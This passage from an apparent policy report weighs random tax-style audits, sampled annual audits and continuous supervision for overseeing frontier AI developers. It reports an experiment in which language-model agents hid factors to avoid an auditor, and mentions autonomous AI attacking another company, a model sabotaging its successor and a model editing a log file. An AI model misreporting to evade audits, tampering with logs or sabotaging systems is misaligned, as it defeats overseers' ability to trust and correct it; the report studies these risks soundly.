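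Weighted results of this kind are a main ingredient of the **tax gap**, the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS (2024) put the gap for 2022 at $696 billion, or about 15 percent of all the tax owed. It expected to collect about $90 billion of this eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, divides the $696 billion into three parts:

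- $539 billion that people left off returns they had filed on time
- $94 billion that they reported but didn't pay on time
- $63 billion owed by people who didn't file

The estimates also show which kinds of income people misreport most. The misreporting rate is 1 percent for wages, which employers also report to the IRS, but about 55 percent for income that few or no other parties report, such as some business and farm income. A legislature could use similar findings about AI developers to decide which facts in a safety report most need a second source.

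The IRS projected the 2022 figure from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, adjusted to match 2022 filings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* (2023) reports an estimated gap of $496 billion a year for those earlier years, also 15 percent of the tax owed. Because both figures rely on the same audits, the unchanged percentage is weak evidence that people behaved the same way in 2022.

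The IRS was due to publish its tax gap estimate for 2023 in the fall of 2025 but hadn't done so by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap the IRS could close. Johnson, a statistician who set up some of the agency's current research, thinks this is a reasonable question but a bad reason to stop publishing, since the missing estimates would help show how recent staffing and tax-law changes have affected compliance.

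The tax gap also shouldn't be read as an estimate of dishonesty. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated losses from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, using data that included evasion in the hidden economy as well as the tax gap. That wide range shows how hard it is to distinguish fraud from honest error, even with decades of audits.

Audits done to measure compliance seem easy to cut. Congress and the public stopped them in the 1990s, budget pressure shrank them in the 2010s, and their results now arrive late. They cost money and bring in less than targeted audits, while the harm from dropping them appears only years later, as the targeting formulas get worse. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to measure compliance should probably write the number of random audits into the law.

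### The Comey and McCabe audits

In July 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the IRS had picked two former FBI leaders for these rare audits. James Comey, the former director, learned in 2019 that the IRS would examine his 2017 return. Andrew McCabe, his former deputy, learned in 2021 that it would examine his 2019 return (Washington Examiner's *Watchdog finds no wrongdoing in Comey and McCabe getting picked for audits*). President Trump had repeatedly attacked both men over the FBI's Russia investigation, and he had nominated the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig. An IRS spokesperson called it "ludicrous and untrue" to suggest that senior officials had targeted anyone, and Rettig asked the inspector general to investigate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

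The *Times* calculated the odds of the IRS choosing both Comey and McCabe at about 1 in 82 million, according to CPA Academy's *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits*. That figure should carry less weight than it seems to, because it depends heavily on which strata they were in. For two people in the strata with the highest chances in those years, the odds would have been about 1 in 28,000, and for two people in the lowest, about 1 in 3.8 billion. People also noticed this pair only after the event, and when a president has many opponents, there are many pairs that could be selected by chance. It took records of the draw to settle whether the selection was random, because the odds alone could not.

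TIGTA found good records for the original draw, which had selected 11,581 returns for 2017 and 10,954 for 2019. The statisticians had given the contractor the seeds and selection rates before each filing season. In July 2022, a different contractor reran the original programs with the same seeds, for the returns processed through April 2018 and July 2020, and got exactly the same selections. The second contractor also read the main selection program line by line and found no code that singled out a taxpayer. A run with a different seed picked different people, as expected. TIGTA compared the files again and concluded that the original draw was random.

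The review also found two flaws. A programming error dating from 2010 made the program keep jumping back to an earlier place in the list of random numbers, so it didn't select exactly the returns the plan called for. The IRS also hadn't kept the original list, so the contractor had to regenerate it from the seed. Neither flaw suggests that someone chose the names, but it's a little worrying that nobody noticed the error for over a decade.

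The more serious problem came after the draw, when executives told the statisticians to cut both samples because the division that does the audits didn't have enough staff. They reduced the 2017 sample to 8,607 in May 2019 and to 4,000 that November, and the 2019 sample to 4,000 after a decision in December 2020. Each cut needed a new seed, which the officials didn't write down before they began.

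Repeating the cut can't show whether the seed was chosen fairly. TIGTA watched an official rerun the programs and confirmed that the seeds produced the final samples, but any seed will reproduce its own sample, however it was chosen. In the 2019 cut, each return had a 37 percent chance of staying in, so an official who wanted to keep one particular person could have tried seeds in private and found a suitable one in fewer than three attempts, on average. The records would look the same as those of an honest draw.

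TIGTA found no misconduct but said it was examining further how officials had chosen the seeds. In his reply for the IRS, quoted in The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*, Johnson described manipulation of the cut as only "theoretically possible". The Associated Press's *IG* (2022) reported that the audits "were conducted at random", which fairly summarizes the original draw but goes further than TIGTA did about the cuts.

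The possible damage was limited, because choosing a seed for the cut could keep someone in the sample or drop them but couldn't add anyone the original draw had missed. Even after the cut, the IRS went on auditing 862 people it had dropped from the 2017 sample, because examiners had already found problems in their returns.

### How to prove that a draw was fair

The case shows that an agency must be able to prove two things about a random draw. The first is that the seed and the program produced the selection, which anyone can check later by rerunning the program with the same seed. The second is that nobody picked the seed for its result, which the agency can prove only if it takes precautions before the draw.

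IRS officials themselves suggested choosing and recording future seeds in front of outsiders as a precaution. An AI regulator could go further and use a number that nobody controls. It might publish the selection program and the list of companies or records on Monday, then take its seed from Wednesday's state lottery. If it later had to shrink the sample, it would follow the same procedure. It should also keep every file so that an outside statistician can repeat the draw years later.

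Using a public seed for the random draw matters more for AI than for tax because there are so few developers. If a regulator picks one developer out of ten, an official testing seeds in private will need ten tries on average to find one that selects a particular company. A company that has quarrelled with the government will suspect that this happened, and without a public seed the regulator will have no good way to rebut the suspicion.

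Exempting sensitive names from random audits would be a poor way to avoid such suspicions. Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, argued that it would be indefensible to spare politically prominent people from random audits that ordinary taxpayers must undergo (CPA Academy). Exemptions would also make the sample less representative and give officials a list of exempt names that they could alter.

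### Combining random and targeted selection

Random audits are an inefficient way to find unpaid tax, so the IRS runs them separately from its targeted audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could both find unpaid tax and measure compliance. The team, which included IRS staff, used results from the random audits of 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had audited every return in this data, the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year and see what each would have found.

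If a tax agency trains a model to predict how much tax an audit would recover, and then audits the returns with the highest predictions, its training data will come mostly from suspicious returns. When the agency uses the model to estimate misreporting on the returns it didn't audit, the estimates for ordinary returns will be systematically wrong.

The team's alternative, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, also starts with predictions. It groups returns with similar predicted risk into bins, gives riskier bins a higher chance of selection, and then draws returns at random within the chosen bin. Because the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results as in a stratified sample. On average, the weights exactly undo the bias from favouring risky returns.

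| Method | Tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The combined method found more than three times as much tax as random selection and had almost no systematic error. However, its estimates varied more when Henderson and colleagues repeated the simulation with different seeds. A typical single estimate was off by about a quarter, compared with about 15 percent for purely random audits. Giving low-risk returns a higher minimum chance of selection can reduce this variation, but the agency then finds less tax.

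Auditing the cases with the highest predictions gave the estimates that varied the least, but they were consistently wrong. This is dangerous because an agency that gets a similar answer every year will tend to believe it.

An AI regulator would probably also want to combine random and targeted audits, since it wants to catch dangerous falsehoods as well as count them. But it has no past audits from which to learn what a suspicious safety report looks like. Even in the simulation, every method began with two years of purely random audits. That suggests starting with random selection and adding targeting later, at least for choosing which records to check.

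### When disclosing more leads to more audits

Another reason to keep some audits random is that companies can influence the data used to target the rest. Suppose a regulator audits companies in proportion to the number of incidents they report, because those that report the most seem to have the most problems. A company can then avoid audits by reporting less.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, worked out the mathematics of this problem in a different setting. They ask a language model to rate how much each part of a question influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor then changes one part at a time and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its report and the auditor's measurement.

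The auditor can run only a few tests, so the measurement is noisy and even an honest report loses points. Suppose a factor really changes the answer half the time, so the honest report is 0.5. With three tests, the average loss from noise is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.08, each time the auditor checks. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid this loss by reporting 0, because the auditor will then never check that factor.

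With a small share of random audits, reporting 0 no longer rules out an audit, so it risks a loss of 0.25 for being wrong plus the 0.08 for noise. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the best-scoring report. The agent hid 36.9 percent of the factors when audits were proportional to reports, and told the truth every time when audits were independent of the reports. When the auditor reserved 10 percent of its budget for independent audits, the agent told the truth about 98 percent of the time.

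The experiment concerned language models explaining their answers, so it isn't direct evidence about companies. Real models mostly followed the incentive when the researchers showed them the payoffs, but did so far less often when they had to work out the incentive themselves. A developer would presumably have lawyers who could work it out. An audit of an honest company still takes up engineers' time and may turn up minor faults, which correspond to the noise in the experiment. If only companies that report incidents are audited, the rule penalises them for candour. This agrees with the theory of audits under commitment, which favours checking the reports that save a company trouble.

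### The burden on honest filers

A person whom the IRS selects at random may have done everything right, and still has to find receipts, take time off work and perhaps pay an accountant. This objection stopped the old audits in the 1990s, and it still applies to the new ones. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, over half of random audits led to a change of less than $200.

Harvard Law School's *The odds are long but not impossible* describes the audit of one of the school's tax clinic clients, who drove a school bus part-time and taught a little on the side. The examiner, who usually dealt with much richer people, was embarrassed to have to check every line, including items that wouldn't normally need proof. The audit ended in a minor adjustment.

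The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who represents taxpayers' interests, says the agency uses people it audits at random as "guinea pigs" to improve its own work. The Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* proposes that Congress pay people whose random audits find nothing wrong, through a tax credit or in some other way. It doesn't ask the IRS to stop these audits, since a break in the 1990s left the agency with outdated formulas for choosing whom to audit and probably led to more audits of honest people. A House committee proposed a credit of up to $3,000 in 1995, but it didn't become law. The Advocate repeated the idea in the *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a yearly list of recommendations to Congress.

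Paying people whose audits find nothing wrong resembles the refunds in Border and Sobel's theory, although the Advocate's reason is fairness and theirs was to make lying less attractive. The fairness argument is weaker for AI developers, because a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford an audit, and with so few companies, each would take its turn fairly often. A more serious concern is that audits would take the engineers who understand the safety tests away from safety work.

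The Advocate also asks Congress to consider waiving any tax, interest and penalties that result from a random audit, unless the examiner finds fraud. People might then be more open with examiners, which would make the measurements more accurate. But a waiver would weaken the deterrent, because careless taxpayers, and those whose fraud the examiner couldn't prove, would owe nothing extra when a random audit found that they had underpaid.

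An AI regulator would face the same trade-off. Engineers may be more willing to show an auditor a near miss that the company never reported if the company won't be penalized for it. But if the regulator waives penalties for everything it finds in random audits, companies have less reason to look for their own mistakes. One compromise, similar to the Advocate's exception for fraud, would be to forgive honest errors found in random audits and keep the full penalty for deliberate falsehoods. How well that would work depends on whether auditors can distinguish between the two.

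## The case for annual audits that sample a company's records

Every company listed on an American stock exchange has an outside auditor examine its accounts each year. Because every company is audited, nobody has to prove that companies were selected fairly. The auditor then uses random sampling to choose which records to check, since there may be thousands of invoices and time for perhaps a hundred. Supporters of annual audits want the same arrangement for frontier developers.

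Auditing every company greatly strengthens deterrence. In the earlier example of a false report worth $100 million, raising the chance of an audit from 1 in 20 to certainty cuts the necessary penalty from $4 billion to $200 million. But this assumes that the auditor still finds half of all lies. An auditor who reads only a sample may never open the record that would expose a lie, so sampling can lower *d*, the chance that an audit detects a lie, and offset some of the gain from raising *p*, the chance of an audit.

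### How a financial auditor draws a sample

Auditors of American listed companies follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audit firms. Many other countries use a version of an international standard, ISA 530. The British version, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The American and British standards differ little on the points that matter here.

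Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a second engineer to approve every change to the filters that stop a model from helping to build weapons, and the company made 4,000 such changes last year (an invented example). Auditors call a rule like this a control, meaning a procedure that should prevent or catch mistakes. To find out whether the company followed it, an auditor would take these steps:

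1. **Define the population and the failure.** The population is the 4,000 changes, and the sampling unit is a single change. A failure, or deviation, is a change that went live without an approval.
2. **Set a tolerable error rate.** This is the highest share of deviations the auditor will accept. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less when the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10 percent or more when there is other evidence or less depends on the control.
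3. **Set a confidence level.** At 95 percent, the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of passing a population whose error rate is really at the tolerable limit.
4. **Draw the sample.** Every change must have some chance of selection, ideally including changes from the whole year.
5. **Examine every item drawn.** If the company has lost the paperwork for one of them and the auditor can't check it another way, it normally counts as a deviation.
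6. **Project the result to the population.** If 2 of 60 changes lack an approval, the best estimate is that 3.3 percent of all 4,000 do.

Projection works a little differently for money. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000, and multiplies by 20 to estimate a total overstatement of $60,000. Correcting only the $3,000 would ignore the 950 items the auditor didn't examine.

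A company will often say that a failure was a one-off. The FRC allows an auditor to accept this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after doing extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. AI auditors would need a similar rule, because a developer can describe almost any safety failure as unique.

Neither standard requires random selection. Auditors may choose items by judgement as long as the sample is representative. The PCAOB does expect such a sample to be at least about as large as a well-designed statistical one. An AI law that copied financial auditing practices would therefore let auditors choose records by judgement, and the company might then be able to predict or influence which records they choose.

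### How many records are enough

Auditors usually start with the smallest sample that would justify a conclusion if it contained no deviations. Suppose that 5 percent of the 4,000 changes lack an approval. A change drawn at random then has a 0.95 chance of having an approval. The chance that two changes are both approved is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that *n* changes are all approved is 0.95 to the power *n*. The auditor wants *n* to be large enough that this chance is small.

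Write *t* for the tolerable rate and *c* for the confidence level. The condition is

(1 − *t*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *c*

Taking logarithms of both sides, and dividing by ln(1 − *t*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *t*)

At 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − *c*) is −2.996. Rounding up to whole records, the results are:

| Tolerable rate | Calculation | Records needed |
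|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4 | 59 |
| 1% | −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1 | 299 |
| 0.1% | −2.996 ÷ −0.0010005 = 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

The size of the population hardly matters unless it is very small, so a sample of 59 records is about as informative about 4 million changes as about 4,000. But each time the auditor makes the tolerable rate ten times stricter, the sample has to be about ten times larger.

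These numbers apply only if the auditor finds nothing wrong. The PCAOB's standard gives the example of a sample of 60 with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent. If the sample contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is probably acceptable, but two or more may be too many. Two out of 60 is 3.3 percent, which is below the tolerable rate, but it is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5 percent, because about 42 percent of samples would contain two deviations or fewer if the true rate were 5 percent. An auditor who wants to tolerate one deviation should draw 93 records at the start, and 124 to tolerate two.

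Financial auditors can often use smaller samples because they have other evidence. An appendix to the PCAOB's standard gives a formula that some of them use for planning:

*AR* = *IR* × *CR* × *AP* × *TD*

*AR* is the risk that a serious error remains after the audit. *IR* is the risk that one arises, *CR* is the risk that the company's controls miss it, and *AP* is the risk that the auditor's other checks miss it, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's. *TD* is the risk that the sample misses it too. Suppose the auditor will accept an *AR* of 5 percent and sets *IR* at 100 percent, *CR* at 50 percent and *AP* at 30 percent. *TD* can then be as high as 33 percent. By the zero-failure formula, the auditor would need only 22 records instead of 59 for a tolerable rate of 5 percent.

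An AI auditor would have less reason to assume that other checks will catch an error. Safety reports have no equivalent of a bank statement to check them against, and there are few past audits to show whether a developer's controls work. If the auditor sets the other three risks at 100 percent, *TD* has to be 5 percent, and the auditor has to rely entirely on the sample to catch errors.

Even a sample of 59 with no unapproved changes is consistent with up to about 200 among the 4,000. That may be fine for invoices, where small errors add up to a small total, but it's less reassuring if any one of those changes could have switched off a filter. Sampling is a good way to learn whether a company usually follows its rules, but it's a poor way to find a single falsified record. If the company has falsified one record out of 4,000, a sample of 59 has about a 1.5 percent chance of including it,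 and the auditor would need to examine 3,800 records to have a 95 percent chance.

The PCAOB's standard deals with part of this problem. Under it, auditors should individually examine any item that could alone be wrong by more than the total error they can tolerate, rather than rely on a sample to include it. At a developer, this would presumably mean reading the full file on every major model release and sampling only the more routine records.

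### Errors that a larger sample won't fix

The formula covers only sampling risk, the risk that the sample happens to differ from the population. Auditors call everything else that can lead them to a wrong conclusion nonsampling risk. For example, they may choose the wrong test for the question, or examine a false record without recognizing that it is false. Checking all 4,000 changes would eliminate sampling risk but wouldn't help with either of these problems.

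The PCAOB gives an example of a badly chosen test, in which an auditor asks customers to confirm the debts listed in a company's books. The auditor may learn from their answers that some of those debts are false, but can't learn about debts that the company left out. To look for missing sales, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

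The same applies to incident reports, because an auditor who samples a developer's incident files will never find an incident for which nobody opened a file. The auditor would do better to sample records the company creates before it decides whether an event counts as an incident, such as alerts from its monitoring software.

Some controls can't be sampled because they leave no trail of documents. An auditor can count approvals but can't draw 59 examples of a safety team's ability to stop a release. Evidence of that ability has to come from interviews and from the few occasions when someone tried to stop one.

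According to the PCAOB's standard, good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level, and the planning formula assumes this has happened. That is plausible for invoices, which auditors have long experience reading. For safety reports, nonsampling risk may well be larger than sampling risk, and a precise sample size would then make the audit seem more reliable than it is.

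### Sampling by the dollar

An invoice for $500,000 usually deserves more attention than one for $500. Auditors can allow for this by using **monetary-unit sampling**, which treats each dollar, rather than each invoice, as the sampling unit.

Suppose customers owe a company $12 million according to its books, and the auditor can tolerate a total overstatement of $600,000, or 5 percent of the total. The formula calls for a sample of 59 dollars, which the auditor might round up to 60. The auditor lines up all the invoices, picks a random starting point within the first $200,000 and selects every 200,000th dollar from there. Every invoice that contains a selected dollar goes into the sample.

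An invoice for $200,000 or more is certain to be selected. One for $50,000 has a 25 percent chance, and one for $500 has a 0.25 percent chance. If the auditor finds that the customer owes only $45,000 on the $50,000 invoice, the invoice is overstated by 10 percent. Each selected dollar represents $200,000, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $20,000 from this one error.

Safety records have no obvious equivalent of the dollar. An auditor could weight training runs by the computing they used, but a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Weighting models by their number of users would give no weight to a model that only the company's staff can use, even though the state laws specifically address the risks from internal use. Dollars can also be added up, so two errors of $300,000 matter as much as one of $600,000, but nobody knows how many missing approvals are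 as bad as one concealed near miss.

Weighting incidents by the company's own severity ratings, probably the most tempting substitute for dollar amounts, would make an auditor least likely to select the incidents that the company had wrongly played down. Monetary-unit sampling has the same weakness because it is designed mainly to find amounts that are too high. If a company has recorded a $500,000 debt as $500, the method will almost certainly skip it. An auditor could still sort incidents into groups by severity, but should draw a reasonable number from the group the company considers trivial.

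### What the AI proposals require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is the most detailed proposal for bringing this model to AI. It would give private auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check developers' safety and security claims, and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

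Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what outside assessors already did when the paper came out in January 2026. It is the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and the auditor looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
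- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

AALs mostly concern how far an auditor has to rely on the company, not statistical confidence. An auditor who checked 2,995 records from a list the company had prepared would have a very precise result about the list, but would still be relying on the company to have made the list complete. An audit would therefore need both a high AAL and an adequate sample.

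Annual audits start in 2028 under Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety and may not have a financial stake in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor must report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. That assessment includes whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, which the auditor can't determine from a sample. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

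The law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the company restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions are understandable for model weights and security plans, but they could make it hard for an auditor to keep enough evidence for someone else to repeat the work.

The Illinois audit also may not cover incident reporting. The law requires an audit of compliance with the section that includes the safety framework and the published risk summaries, but the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section. An auditor would have to check whether the company follows its own procedures for handling incidents, but perhaps not whether it reported each one to the state. However, a later provision on recognizing equivalent federal rules suggests that the audits do cover incident reporting.

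The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The audit terms are very close to those in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned an earlier finding.

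The bill and the Illinois law both leave most of the detail to others, including how to sample:

| Check | What the auditor judges | How often | Who decides on sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The company's claims, systems and practices | At intervals and after major changes | The auditor |
| Illinois law | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules | Yearly from 2028 | The auditor, who must describe the method used |
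| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Whether the company follows its own framework | Yearly | The auditor, who must describe the method used |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | The verifier proposes methods, and the regulator approves them and sets minimum requirements |

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their standards for auditing financial statements, which permit sampling but don't require it. AI safety has no equally settled standards yet, so the first few auditors will strongly influence what counts as enough, and a company could satisfy the law with an auditor who looked at ten records that seemed typical. The requirement to describe the method offers some protection, because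 outsiders could see that the sample was small unless the company redacted that part.

The FRONTIER Act offers more ways to fix this. Its regulator could require verifiers to draw random samples of a minimum size. It could also order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. Choosing some of those findings at random would make these assessments random audits of the verifiers.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House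 committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. This is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin argued in a press release from Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would affect only a handful of companies and spare startups. If the bill passes, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal rules in place of its own, as long as the federal rules are at least as strict.

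### Why advocates prefer private auditors to government inspectors

The main reason is expertise. Brundage and colleagues don't want oversight to depend entirely on governments having enough skilled people and keeping up with the technology. The slow start of New York's AI office suggests this worry is reasonable. An audit firm can pay higher salaries than a state agency and use the same team at several developers.

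It is less clear whether there are enough competent firms. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Illinois state representative Daniel Didech defended the audit requirement by pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, and list expanding the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. With perhaps ten developers to audit, the market needs only a few good firms, but a company or regulator that wanted to replace an auditor would then have few alternatives.

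Another argument for audits is that a verifier can change its tests when models change, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a statute. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The drawback is that the public has to trust the verifier's choice of test. The bill tries to make verifiers careful by allowing a verifier's licence to be revoked if a model it has verified turns out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main penalty they face.

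Companies may also be more willing to show their records to an auditor than to the government. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. The auditor can then publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential information it is based on.

Cooley sees the Illinois law as part of a wider move from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that the processes work, and compares the law with the audits in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. A capable public body is still needed. The PCAOB oversees financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

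### A good process and a dangerous model

An auditor who approves a bank's accounts vouches only for the accounts, not for the bank's business. A safety audit can have the same limitation. Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to give each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and treats any score below 60 percent as safe. The latest model scores 55 percent. The company ran the test on the right version, recorded the score correctly and had two managers sign the release. An auditor could check every document and find nothing wrong, yet the model might still help someone make a weapon because the questions were poor or the threshold was too high.

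The Illinois audit is open to this objection because it mainly measures a company against a framework that the company wrote itself. It could reward vagueness, since a company that promises little can easily comply. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of just confirming that the company applied its own.

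The FRONTIER Act tries to answer the objection by having verifiers judge whether the safeguards of the largest developers are adequate. The bill defines adequate as safe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right sort of question, but it is much harder to answer than whether a form has two signatures, because verifiers must estimate how likely a catastrophe is and have no population of past catastrophes to sample. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

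Process audits would still be worth having, because an auditor with the logs has a good chance of noticing that a developer skipped a test or left out a bad result. Those are also the clearest cases of a company making a false statement. But the public and the regulator could mistake a clean report on the process for evidence that the model is safe.

Even the narrower job depends on the company having kept good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The compliance audits in Illinois and in the bill give the auditor access to a developer's records but don't specify which records the developer must create as it works. If nobody wrote down why the company changed a threshold in March,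 an auditor who arrives in December can rely only on people's memories.

The annual schedule is a weakness for a similar reason. A company's models can change after an audit, unlike its accounts for last year. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire when the facts behind them change. They would keep periodic audits for slow-moving matters such as governance, add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

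## The case for continuous supervision of every large developer

With about ten companies to oversee, a government could afford to have staff following each of them all year. It would not have to choose which developers to audit, or wait for the next annual visit to learn what had changed. Governments already oversee nuclear power plants and the biggest banks this way.

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for doing the same in AI in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Wills thinks governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would achieve their aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

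A shorter piece by Wills, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can get information without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They can also use their own judgement in deciding how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product. Auditors usually have some power to get information but very little discretion over how to respond.

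Under Wills's plan, the law would forbid companies to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The government could therefore avoid rigid rules for now and still act quickly later.

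### What an annual audit could miss

If a safeguard fails at a random time between two annual audits, it will have been broken for six months, on average, when the auditor returns. A company that releases a model every two months would release about three models in that time. Supervisors who checked the same safeguard every two weeks would find the failure after a week, on average.

More may also be changing between annual audits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

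Another argument is that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before launch. In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, also worries that a model in use inside a company could sabotage its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use.

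Supervisors would also get to know the company. In the earlier example of a model that edits a log file, a supervisor who had read the monitoring alerts every week for a year might know that such edits were unusual, and which engineer to ask about them. Supervisors can also ask for things the company didn't expect, whereas a company that knows what the annual audit covers can tidy up those records in advance.

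Supervisors still can't read everything. A team of 20 has to rely on summaries from a company of several thousand people, and employees who want to hide something can discuss it in person. Supporters of continuous supervision reply that an annual auditor has the same problem with less time and less access, which is true but doesn't establish how much more the supervisors would find.

Continuous supervision raises *p* in the deterrence condition to 1 and probably raises *d* too. If supervisors would find 90 percent of false reports, a penalty of about $111 million would offset the $100 million gain in the earlier example, compared with $200 million for annual audits that find half of them.

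The cost looks manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Supervising ten AI developers with teams of that size would take 150 to 200 people. If each person cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), each team would cost $6 million to $8 million a year, which the government could collect from the company in fees, as bank regulators commonly do. Hiring the people would be harder. Wills admits that governments often won't match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract enough candidates.

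### How tax agencies and bank regulators treat their largest subjects

The IRS audits big companies at a much higher rate than individuals. It audited 8.8 percent of corporations with more than $250 million in assets for the 2019 tax year, according to the plan it published in 2024. GAO reported in a 2022 study that the rate for individual returns for the same year was 0.25 percent.

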